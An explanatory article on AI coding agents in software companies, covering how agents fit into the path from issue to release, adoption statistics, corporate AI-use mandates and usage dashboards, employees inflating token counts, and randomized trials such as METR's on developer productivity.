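# AI agents in software companies: required use, measured productivity and oversight

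## How a software change is made, and where AI agents enter

An AI coding agent is a program that plans and carries out software work over many steps, such as reading and editing files, running tests and proposing changes to a company's code. It is built around a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including program code. Coding agents came into ordinary use in early 2025. By the second half of 2026, most professional developers worked with one, and many software companies had gone from offering agents to requiring them. An agent takes over some stages of software work and leaves others to people, so this section first describes how a change is made without one.

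### From a request to the live system

Suppose an online shop wants to give customers 10% off any order above €100. Someone in marketing or product management records the request as an issue, an entry in a shared list of tasks. The exact rule is a business decision, which includes whether to apply the discount before or after any voucher. For a customer with a €110 basket and a €20 voucher, subtracting the voucher first reduces the order to €90, which is too little to qualify for the discount, so the customer pays €90. If the shop takes off the 10% first, the customer pays €79.

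A developer then takes on the issue and writes the code. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which holds all the project's files and their history. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer works on a branch, a separate line of the code where unfinished work cannot affect colleagues, and records progress in commits. A commit groups related edits under a short description, and the team can undo it later. While writing the code, the developer decides which file the rule belongs in, what happens at exactly €100 and how to round the cents. A careful developer also writes tests, small programs that check, for instance, that a €90 order still costs €90 and that a €110 order now costs €99.

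When the rule works on the developer's own machine, the developer opens a pull request, which shows the proposed change to the rest of the team. The company's servers usually run all the tests again. A colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. After approval, one of the two merges it into the shared code that everyone works from. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the team removes it with another change, called a revert.

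Customers won't see the discount until the company creates a release, a numbered version of the software with a list of what is new, and installs it on the live system, the one customers use. In some companies, a release manager picks the day. In others, a program installs every merged change within minutes, so the reviewer's approval is the last decision a person makes before the rule applies to real orders.

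### The same change with three kinds of tool

AI tools enter this sequence at different points. Demirer and colleagues distinguish autocomplete, "sync" agents that work while the developer watches, and "async" agents that work on their own. The table applies their scheme to the discount rule.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agent | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the rule is | Person | Person | Person |
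| Writing the code and tests | Person, with suggested lines | Agent, while a person watches | Agent |
| Committing | Person | Person, with the agent's help | Agent |
| Opening the pull request | Person | Person, with the agent's help | Agent |
| Reviewing and merging | Person | Person | Person |
| Releasing | Person, or an automatic installer | Person, or an automatic installer | Person, or an automatic installer |

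Autocomplete is the oldest of these. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform that hosts much of the world's software, launched Copilot in June 2022. The developer types a comment such as "10% off orders above 100" and the tool proposes the next few lines, which the developer accepts, edits or ignores. Typing gets faster, but every human step remains. The developer still runs into the voucher problem while writing the lines where the voucher and discount interact.

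With a supervised agent, the developer describes the task in a sentence or two, either inside the code editor (as with Cursor) or in a separate window (as with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex). The agent searches the repository for the place where the checkout adds up an order, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. This spares the developer most of the typing and much of the searching. A developer who is paying attention will see if the agent subtracts the voucher first, and can interrupt it. The developer also approves the edits and remains responsible for what goes into the pull request.

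With an agent that works alone, that moment comes at the end. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer starts it by assigning it an issue, as they would a colleague. The agent runs on a rented machine in a data center, where it finds the relevant code, makes the edits, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The developer then gets a notification. The developer no longer has to choose an approach or write, test and describe the change, but still states the task, reviews the result and decides whether to merge it. By the time of that review, the agent has settled whatever the issue left open. Its tests will probably not expose the voucher problem either, since an agent that assumed the voucher comes first will tend to write tests that assume the same.

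Demirer and colleagues note that the last two kinds overlap, because Codex and Claude Code can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer watches. Knowing which product a company has bought is therefore little help in judging how much supervision its code receives.

A less visible loss is that when an agent writes the discount rule, the reviewer may be the only person who understands it. If a person had written it and a colleague had reviewed it, two people would understand it. Raida (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined 25,264 pull requests by agents in 2,361 popular open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The most common arrangement was for one person to review the agent's work, correct it, or do both. The pull requests date from May to July 2025, when the typical project had only one or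 two of them, and a company can insist on a second reviewer where a volunteer project cannot. But having a single reviewer is a natural result of using an agent, because the person who assigned the task is the obvious one to check it.

### Tokens, credentials and the test copy

Companies count and pay for the work of agents in tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) defines tokens as the basic unit that most AI models read and generate. An agent uses tokens for everything it reads and writes, including files it opens but never changes, so a ten-line discount rule can use many thousands. Token counts measure only the volume of text, and they are loosely related to the number of users. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, found that in mid-2026 only 17.3% of the people who used ChatGPT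 or Codex through an organization's account had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Yet Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens in those accounts.

Credentials are the keys, passwords and access tokens that let a person or a program act on a system. (An access token is a kind of password, unrelated to the tokens on the bill.) Credentials limit what an agent can do, whatever its instructions. A supervised agent on a developer's laptop often runs under the developer's account. Unless someone restricts it, it can reach everything the developer can, which may include the shop's customer database. An agent on a rented machine starts with whatever credentials the company has placed there.

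Most companies try a release on a test copy of the system, called staging, before installing it on the live system, called production. Staging runs the same code with invented orders and a payment service that moves no money, so nobody overpays if the discount goes wrong there. On the live system, a revert restores the old code but does not undo all the effects of a mistake. The shop still owes refunds to the customers it overcharged, and deleted orders stay deleted unless a backup exists. Keeping the two systems separate also depends on credentials, because a command meant for staging can change real orders if staging holds a key to the live database.

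Most developers still don't use AI for that last stage. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large yearly survey. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, and 61% used it to find errors. Only 20% used it to install, run or repair live systems.

### How common agents are

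Figures on this subject mix several quantities: how many developers use agents at all, how many use them daily, and how much code or how many pull requests come from AI. These quantities differ widely, and each has its own weaknesses as a measure.

The strongest evidence on use comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% of whom used coding agents at work at least once a week between May and July 2026. JetBrains sells such tools, but it weighted the answers by region, employment status and familiarity with its own products, which removes some of the obvious bias. *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (Kapani, 2026) distinguishes purchase from use. It reports on a survey of nearly 600 people by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, in which adoption of Claude Code was 78%, while 50% named it as the tool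 in most active use. The article presents the 50% as daily use, but the survey question did not ask about daily use.

Daily use is lower and less certain. JetBrains put it at 68%. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll from April 2026, 37% used agents at work daily, up from 14% in 2025. That poll was slightly earlier, covered all kinds of work, and included students and academic researchers, which may explain part of the gap. The main Stack Overflow survey, published in October, gives 73%, but only among people who already use coding assistants or agents. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents to that yearly survey volunteer, mostly through Stack Overflow's own channels, and that its question about AI changed in 2026, which weakens comparisons with earlier years. These figures suggest that daily use had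 become normal, but not universal, among professional developers by mid-2026.

Counts of pull requests don't depend on who answers a survey. GitHub announced in October 2026 that agents now start 40% of pull requests (Constantin, *GitHub Universe*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026), the share was 17% in March, and agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. If these figures are right, the total number of pull requests also rose to roughly two and a half times its level six months before, leaving more for people to review or choose not to review. The 40% covers everything on GitHub, from student exercises to bank software, and doesn't measure how many of the pull requests were merged. The share looks smaller for code on which much other software depends. AI World (2026)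 found that 10% of pull requests in a million critical open-source repositories named an agent as co-author in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October.

Companies like to announce what share of their code AI writes, but these figures are hard to compare. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports this figure alongside a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. The two percentages count different things, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Web developers' estimates doubled from about 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, according to *The Hype Meets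 the Data* (2026), a blog post on a survey of 7,258 of them. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* warns that developers who already use AI are more likely to respond to such a survey. By October, Pichai had dropped the measure because it was no longer relevant and Google now tracked productivity and quality, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026).

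### What a company needs to find out

A company that introduces agents has to ask whether its employees use them, and how. Paying for a license, trying an agent once a week and spending a day handing tasks to several agents at once all count as adoption, but they change the work to very different degrees.

More code does not guarantee more useful software. Demirer and colleagues find that the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing it. Few companies can tell whether their AI tools lead to more useful software. Kapani reported that 31% of organizations in the LeadDev survey measured the effect of their AI tools, and another 48% were still working out how to.

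Another question is whether anyone can still answer for the result. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most common attitude to AI output, at 48%, was to trust it when it is easy to verify. The discount rule is easy to verify, provided someone thinks to check the voucher. When a customer complains that they paid €90 instead of €79, someone at the shop should be able to say which price was intended and find out why the code charged the other one, and should have the authority to correct it.

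## How companies require and track the use of agents

From the spring of 2025, many software companies began to require employees to use AI, because buying licenses did not ensure that they would. Under such a requirement, usually called a mandate, a company's leaders tell employees to use AI or to reach an output that they believe AI has made possible. Most mandates cover AI tools in general, which for developers now mainly means coding agents.

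Two surveys give a rough idea of how far mandates had spread by the fall of 2025. According to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*, 58% of 1,295 companies told AI Resume Builder that they required at least some employees to use AI tools. That figure includes companies whose rule covers only one department. Slashdot's *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI* reports on a survey of workers by Section, an AI consulting firm. In October 2025, 42% of tech industry workers said their direct manager expected them to use AI in their daily work, up from 32% eight months earlier.

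### From a stated expectation to dismissal

The mildest mandate is a statement of what management expects. On April 7, 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which provides software for online shops, sent a memo to all staff. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, quotes its best-known phrase, that embracing AI is "a baseline expectation". Lütke set no quota, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job*, Shopify added AI to its performance and peer review questionnaires, and teams that wanted to hire had to show why AI could not do the job. The hiring rule puts more pressure on managers than on individual developers, since a team that can't explain its use of AI may not be allowed to hire.

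A company that expects employees to use AI may also give them time to learn it. When the language-learning company Duolingo declared itself "AI-first" later that month, its chief engineering officer, Natalie Glance, told engineers to try AI first on every task and to spend 10% of their time experimenting with and learning about the tools.

The best-known target for AI use is Amazon's, and accounts of it differ. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which relies on unnamed sources of the Financial Times, describes a goal of 80% of developers using AI at least once a week. A blog post by Docker, which sells software for isolating agents, describes a narrower goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, by the end of 2025, and says an internal memo of November 24 set it. The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) quotes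 the two senior vice presidents who signed that memo as making Kiro the "recommended" tool, which is much weaker than setting a target for its use. The evidence therefore better supports a target for AI use of any kind. PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* reports that Amazon denies having a central mandate.

Use once a week is a low target, since 90% of professional developers in the JetBrains survey already met it by mid-2026. A company that sets this target today will learn little from meeting it.

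Other companies have made AI use a criterion in performance reviews, where it can affect pay and promotion. Meta told employees in 2025 to start documenting their "AI-driven impact", and this became a formal part of evaluations in 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Google had no mandate in mid-2025. Slashdot reports that it began to count AI use in some software engineers' reviews in 2026, although in early February eWeek still listed Google among the companies that had not formally done so. Managers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, consider AI adoption when deciding promotions. A leaked memo to senior staff at the consulting firm Accenture tied eligibility for promotion to AI use.

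These criteria differ in what the employee has to show. Lendi, an Australian home-loan company, announced in May 2026 that its annual reviews would cover employees' AI usage, the agents working for them and how well those agents perform (McCann, 2026, *AI Not Optional*). Omnisend, which makes marketing software, offers raises of 2% to 4% to outstanding users of AI. It judges them by the time and money they save, the concrete results of their AI workflows and how many colleagues adopt those workflows (Munis, 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*). Omnisend's criteria don't reward an employee just for leaving an agent running, as a review based on usage alone would.

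Some companies set targets for output rather than tool use. Micha Kaufman, chief executive of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, told 250 employees in 2025 that he expected them to double or triple their output. Amazon's retail division wants most of its engineering teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold, according to People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*. Another software company ordered its developers to double their output, and researchers have since measured the results. A team under an output target can in principle choose its own methods, but it has no way to report that AI doesn't help with its work, because managers set the target on the assumption that it does.

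The strictest mandate makes AI use a condition of employment. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in a podcast interview in August 2025 that he had given engineers about a week to sign up for AI coding tools, and had dismissed some who missed the deadline without a good reason. The engineers only had to set up the tools, and did not yet have to use them every day. Most executives have stopped at warnings. Andrew Anagnost, who heads the design-software company Autodesk, said that AI holdouts "probably won't survive long term".

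### What the dashboards record

To enforce a requirement to use AI, managers can often look up usage figures that would have taken a survey a few years ago, because most AI tools log every session. AWS managers have dashboards that show individual engineers' AI use. Amazon also has an internal system, Clarity, that tracks AI use by team and gives at least some managers details of which tools people use, according to two unnamed people in *Amazon Tracking Employee Usage of AI*. Clarity also records office attendance.

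Among the documented cases, Amazon's retail division tracks AI use most extensively. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) lists measures from an internal document that Business Insider obtained, including monthly active users, weekly deployments per engineer (how often new code goes onto the live system) and a "Value Deriving Event", which counts how often engineers generate output or give feedback with AI tools. The division also asks engineers how likely they are to recommend the tools. It aims to have 80% of teams adopt "AI-native" practices, and about 60% had done so by February 2026.

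Each of these numbers can go up without any more useful software coming out.

| Measure | Where in use | A way to raise it without more useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | Amazon's retail division | Open the tool once in the period |
| Tokens | Amazon, Meta | Run agents on tasks nobody needs |
| Lines of code written with AI | Meta | Accept longer code than the task requires |
| Value Deriving Events | Amazon's retail division | Ask for more drafts and rate each one |
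| Deployments per engineer | Amazon's retail division | Split one change into several |

A low usage figure is just as hard to interpret. The developer may have tasks that agents handle badly, or may never have learned to use an agent well. The developer may also be using a different tool, as some Autodesk employees did when they secretly used Cursor while the company still blocked it. The dashboard shows the same figure in all three cases, but the company should leave the first developer alone, offer the second training, and approve the third's tool.

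Engineers at Amazon complained that measures of success were unclear and that they had to report their own progress. The company responded by replacing the manual reports with automatic tracking, which saves engineers time but removes the only place where they could explain their numbers.

### The arguments for and against requiring use

The main argument for a mandate is that most people won't try something new without an incentive, as Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, says in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Meta's experience fits this. Its internal surveys found that large parts of the engineering workforce were not consistently using the tools they already had, and Meta introduced the review criterion in response.

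A related argument for requiring agents is that using them well takes practice. A developer who tries an agent for a day may well be slower than without it, and may give up before learning which tasks it suits. Ragan's *Amazon’s AI push runs into employee friction* quotes a commentator, Gee, who says that early slowness is to be expected and compares AI to the internet, which did not speed up work at once either. If this is right, employees who choose for themselves whether to use agents will tend to stop too early. In a survey by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, more than a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take more time. Some were surely right about those tasks and others would have gained from a few more weeks of practice, but neither the survey nor a company's usage data can distinguish the two groups.

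Roy Akerman of the security company Silverfort favors mandates on security grounds because they steer employees toward approved tools. Joshua Brown, the security chief at Spektrum Labs, expects the opposite effect, because employees who need to look like keen users but find the approved tool awkward will turn to one the company has not checked. Who is right probably depends on how good the approved tool is.

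Opponents of mandates reply that good tools spread without force, and Amazon's experience gives them some support. In *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, Tangermann recounts that developers kept asking for Claude Code and Codex while the company was promoting Kiro and restricting alternatives, and that Amazon eventually gave in. According to Docker, some 1,500 engineers had signed an internal forum post arguing that tools such as Claude Code did better than Kiro on real work. A spokesperson answered that 83% of Amazon's engineers use Kiro, but that figure doesn't show how many would have chosen it if management hadn't recommended it and limited the alternatives.

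The Amazon and Autodesk cases show that many developers want agents badly enough to argue for them or break rules. They are weaker evidence about the colleagues who never asked for agents, who are the people a mandate is meant to reach. But the cases suggest that a company with low adoption should first check whether it has bought the wrong tool.

The other objection is that a single quota ignores differences between tasks. An agent may do well on a routine change to a website and badly on an old system that few people understand. Some Meta employees objected for this reason, saying the review criterion penalizes people in specialized roles. Dustin Snyder, a workforce consultant, would leave AI use out of reviews entirely. "You give people an outcome and let them choose the method of achieving it," Snyder told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals.

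Both sides could accept a requirement to spend time learning to use AI, such as Duolingo's 10% of working time, because it helps keep people from giving up early but doesn't dictate how they do each task. A requirement to keep using AI after that is harder to defend, because by then the developer knows more than the manager about where agents help.

### Goodhart's law and tokenmaxxing

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If developers start an agent when they think it will help, a high token count suggests that they have found many uses for agents. Once the count affects their standing, they also have a reason to start agents just to raise it, and their manager can't tell from the count which reason they had.

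Suppose the online shop from the discount example employs two developers, Mira and Jonas, and pays €2 per million tokens. In March, Mira uses 40 million tokens and finishes eight changes that reach customers and stay in place. She plans each task before she starts an agent and gives it only the files it needs. Jonas uses 400 million tokens and finishes four such changes. He sets three agents to work on every task, keeps the best result, and has a fourth agent rewrite the documentation every night. A ranking by token use would put Jonas first, with ten times Mira's total, but he finishes half as many changes and his tokens cost €200 per change, compared with €10 for hers.

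So far the token count has some use, because the shop can see that Mira uses agents sparingly and ask her why. In April, management publishes the ranking and hints that it will matter in performance reviews. Mira then has an agent summarize the entire repository every night. Her count rises to 500 million tokens, which moves her from last to first on the dashboard. Her bill rises from €80 to €1,000, and she finishes eight changes, as before.

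Counting finished changes would be better, but Jonas may have spent March on the payment system, where a single change takes a week. Goodhart's law applies to this count too. If the shop rewarded the number of changes, either developer could deliver the discount rule in four small pieces.

Employees at some companies have inflated their use of AI, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". At Amazon, employees built an unofficial leaderboard, KiroRank, that ranked colleagues by their AI use but carried no prize. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some were running agents on pointless tasks to climb it. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several told the newspaper that they suspected managers of looking at it anyway. Employees also admitted to 404 Media, a technology news site, that they had cheated, one of them after management had said they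 weren't using AI enough.

Amazon shut down the leaderboard, KiroRank, on May 29. The company told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank had been a trial version that only some employees used. It also said that it measures tokens to understand cost and discourages using them to judge developers' productivity.

At Meta, an employee built a similar ranking of the company's roughly 85,000 workers, called "Claudeonomics". It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per person. This ranking also came down after press reports, but Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has defended heavy use. He said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive. If so, Meta pays twice as much for at least five times the work, cutting the cost per unit of work by at least 60%. But this is an executive's estimate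 for one exceptional engineer, who may use so many tokens because they have many good ideas for using them. A colleague who spent as much without such ideas would cost Meta twice as much without producing more.

Companies lost patience with this because of the cost. An unnamed company spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude in one month because it had set no limits on employees' use, according to an Axios report that Osmonbekov cites. Microsoft canceled Claude Code licenses in its Experiences and Devices division over costs and moved the engineers to its own Copilot tool, the Miami Herald reports.

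Agent use also creates work for colleagues. In September 2026, seventeen months after the memo, Lütke complained that some Shopify workers were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that others then have to review. The senders look productive on a usage dashboard even though they take up other people's time. Warning signs are therefore easiest to find by comparing numbers: token use that grows while releases stay flat, agents running on work that matches no recorded issue, or heavy users whose pull requests take unusually long to review.

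### What companies changed in 2026

Duolingo made the clearest retreat. On April 28, 2025, its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that the company would judge employees partly on their AI use. The announcement, which also covered hiring and the replacement of contractors, angered many of Duolingo's users. In April 2026, von Ahn said that Duolingo had dropped the criterion. By his account, it did so because employees asked whether the company just wanted them to use AI for AI's sake. He said that what matters most is doing one's job as well as possible, and that if AI can't help with that, "I'm not going to force you". Duolingo still uses AI widely.

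Amazon's change is more ambiguous. On October 27, 2026, it published a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, by Terk Terkowitz, one of its most senior engineers. Terkowitz (2026) calls token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures, and warns that they can raise costs and complexity if managers turn them into targets. Terkowitz calls it "a finding, not a failing" when an engineer's work does not benefit from current AI tools, and says the engineer should document why and tell colleagues and the manager.

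But Terkowitz also tells engineers to work AI into their daily routine as soon as possible, and Amazon is keeping the measures. According to the memo, long-term outcomes are the right thing to measure, but they arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. The flawed measures are available now and "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Terkowitz attributes this correlation partly to higher productivity on the teams that have embraced AI the most.

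Even if the correlation is real, it may be a poor guide to action, because teams that use agents heavily may have work that suits agents or may have been faster to begin with. If this selection effect accounts for much of the correlation, pushing a low-use team to use agents more will raise its token bill but do little else. Terkowitz partly guards against this by advising managers to find out why people in the bottom tenth of AI use rely on it so little, and to check whether the output of those in the top tenth has risen to match their use. Managers who follow this advice use the number to decide whom to talk to, and wait until after they have talked to make a judgment.

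The other companies have mostly adjusted their mandates. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told IT Brew that reviews are based on the "impact generated by these tools" and not on how much people use them, though Meta's dashboards still track adoption by team. Google no longer cites the share of its code that AI writes, but AI use may still count in engineers' reviews. SHRM reported in August that Accenture had asked employees to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails and presentations because of the cost. Accenture had also tied promotion to AI use, so its staff now have to use AI enough to advance, but not on the simple tasks where use is easiest to show.

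Companies now setting a requirement can learn from these corrections. Brown suggests that management state the result it wants, because employees told to use AI for 40 hours a month have to guess what for. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the employer-review site Glassdoor, prefers competitions to leaderboards. In a competition, employees present a use of AI that improved something, and colleagues can copy it. People learn very little from a ranking by token use.

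None of this helps if employees don't believe they can safely report a failure. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, notes that Amazon invites engineers to say where AI does not help while telling managers to watch the lowest users, who may be the same people. Engineers will decide which of the two matters more for their careers, and a company can find out what they decided by counting the reports. If hundreds of developers have used agents for six months and none has documented a task where the agent didn't help, they are probably keeping those findings to themselves.

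## Testing whether agents make individual developers faster

A developer can honestly misjudge whether an agent saved time. If Mira finishes the discount rule in three hours with an agent, nobody can observe how long she would have needed without one. Researchers estimate it from similar tasks that developers did without AI, from the same developer's work in other weeks, or from the developer's own guess.

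Published results differ partly because researchers measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A single study typically used five. They conclude that assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not yet justify simple, universal conclusions.

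Results can also look further apart than they are when researchers use different units. If a ten-hour task now takes five hours, one researcher may report 50% less time, another twice the speed, and a third 100% more output. Converting results to one unit lets a company compare studies or vendors' claims directly. For example, 26% more output in the same hours means about 21% less time per task.

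### Assigning AI at random

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which developers or tasks get AI. With enough of them, the two groups differ on average only in their access to AI. This avoids the selection effect that makes Amazon's correlation between AI use and output hard to interpret.

The largest trials tested autocomplete tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company that gave a random subset of 4,867 developers access to one. Developers who used it completed an estimated 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true increase is probably between about 6% and 46%, which is within about two standard errors of the estimate. Less experienced developers gained more.

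Thomas, who leads a software team in Germany, searched in August 2026 for studies that randomly chose which developers got an AI tool, and found only four. Thomas notes in *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (2026) that the effect was clearly larger than its uncertainty only at Microsoft. In one of the four studies, 96 Google developers did the same prescribed task in the summer of 2024. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average and the others 114, but the researchers warned that the uncertainty was large. Another study followed 106 developers at a large software company for three weeks. Their recorded work did not change, although 84% reported positive changes in their daily work.

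The remaining trial in Thomas's list found a slowdown. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran it between February and June 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), outside experts had predicted even larger reductions, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

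These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Developers who have worked on a project for years are already fast in it. They also know much that the project's files don't state, and they have to explain this to the AI or correct its work afterwards. A prescribed task depends less on such unwritten knowledge. The 19% figure therefore applies to experts working in familiar code with the tools of early 2025, and is weak evidence about the agents that companies bought in 2026.

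In most newer trials, researchers choose the tasks, so participants can't leave out the ones AI would help with most. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), product designers and product managers with access to Figma Make, a tool that turns written prompts into designs, finished a set of tasks in 27% less time, or about 15 minutes faster. However, the researchers in such trials may choose tasks that suit the tool, and the saving on those tasks may be much larger than the saving in an ordinary week.

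A trial can also end too early to show whether an agent's advantage lasts. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. They randomly assigned some students an agent that edited their code and the others a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own programs with only the chatbot to help. The agent group lost most of its lead in this second task, and its members also did much worse on questions about their own code.

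If Mira has to change the discount rule next month, the time she spends working out what the agent wrote counts toward the time the first change took. At work she would probably use an agent for the second change too, so the students' result applies mostly when she can't use one, such as during an outage or when the agent fails to solve the problem.

### Why METR no longer trusts its second trial

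In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, gives the results and the reasons for doubting them. METR (2026) reports separate results for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and the 47 who were new.

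| Developers | Change in time with AI | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both ranges from the second trial include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speedup. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much more.

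The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. When METR asked, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have been randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others declined to take part, which became easier after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

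Suppose Mira has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each, a saving of 10%, and the other four to three hours each, a saving of 70%. Her total falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If she joins a trial but holds back the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial compares 60 hours with 54 and finds a saving of 10%. Adding more developers like Mira would make the estimate more precise but leave it at 10%.

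The real distortion in METR's results is probably smaller than in Mira's. Most developers did not report holding back any tasks, and METR believes the problem affects a minority of tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that losing such tasks lowers the estimate. It doesn't show by how much, because the 12% comes only from promising tasks that developers were still willing to risk doing by hand.

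A second difficulty is measuring how long a task took. Suppose Jonas starts an agent on a task at 9:00, works on something else until 11:00, and then spends half an hour checking the agent's result. If he logs two and a half hours, he counts time spent on other work. If he logs half an hour, he leaves out any interruptions from the agent. Researchers could ask him to do one task at a time, but they would exclude a way of working that may save him a lot of time. METR also analyzed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code in January 2026. Of the seven people involved, the one with the largest apparent time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

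METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, prescribed tasks, and randomly assigning AI use by developer instead of by task. Each participant would then use AI for everything or not at all, so participants would have less reason to hold tasks back. But more people would probably refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

A company about to introduce an agent is in a better position to test it than METR was, because its developers aren't used to the agent yet. It can choose at random which half of its teams get access first, give the others access two months later, and compare the two halves during those two months. It should check that the waiting teams don't use a similar tool in the meantime. If it randomizes individual tasks instead of teams, it should record which tasks developers leave out of the test and how many they abandon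 in each group. When many more tasks remain unfinished without AI than with it, comparing only the finished ones understates or overstates the effect.

### What usage records can establish

Once most employees use AI, a company no longer has a natural comparison group. Taking the tool away from a random group would disrupt their work and measure the effect of losing a tool they had learned to rely on. For these reasons, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) used Microsoft's records instead in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*. They followed 16,223 of the company's software engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks without it. The table counts every suggestion, prompt and accepted suggestion as an interaction.

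| Copilot interactions in a week | Share of all weeks | Additional pull requests, compared with weeks without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | |
| 1 to 41 | 22.6% | 21% |
| 42 to 164 | 22.5% | 39% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | 41% |

Because the comparison is between weeks of the same person's work, the result can't be explained by lasting differences between engineers, such as skill or role, but it could still be explained by differences between weeks. Suppose Jonas spends one week building something he has already planned. He writes code all day, so Copilot makes many suggestions, and he opens six pull requests. The next week he sits in planning meetings, hardly uses Copilot and opens one. His records would link Copilot to pull requests even if the tool had no effect, because both depended on how much coding he had to do.

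Heilman and colleagues therefore compared weeks in which an engineer had spent similar amounts of time in code editors and web browsers. This accounts for weeks in which the engineer worked more hours. It may also underestimate Copilot's effect, because if an engineer finishes a task sooner and spends the rest of the day on more coding, only the higher output per hour counts as a gain.

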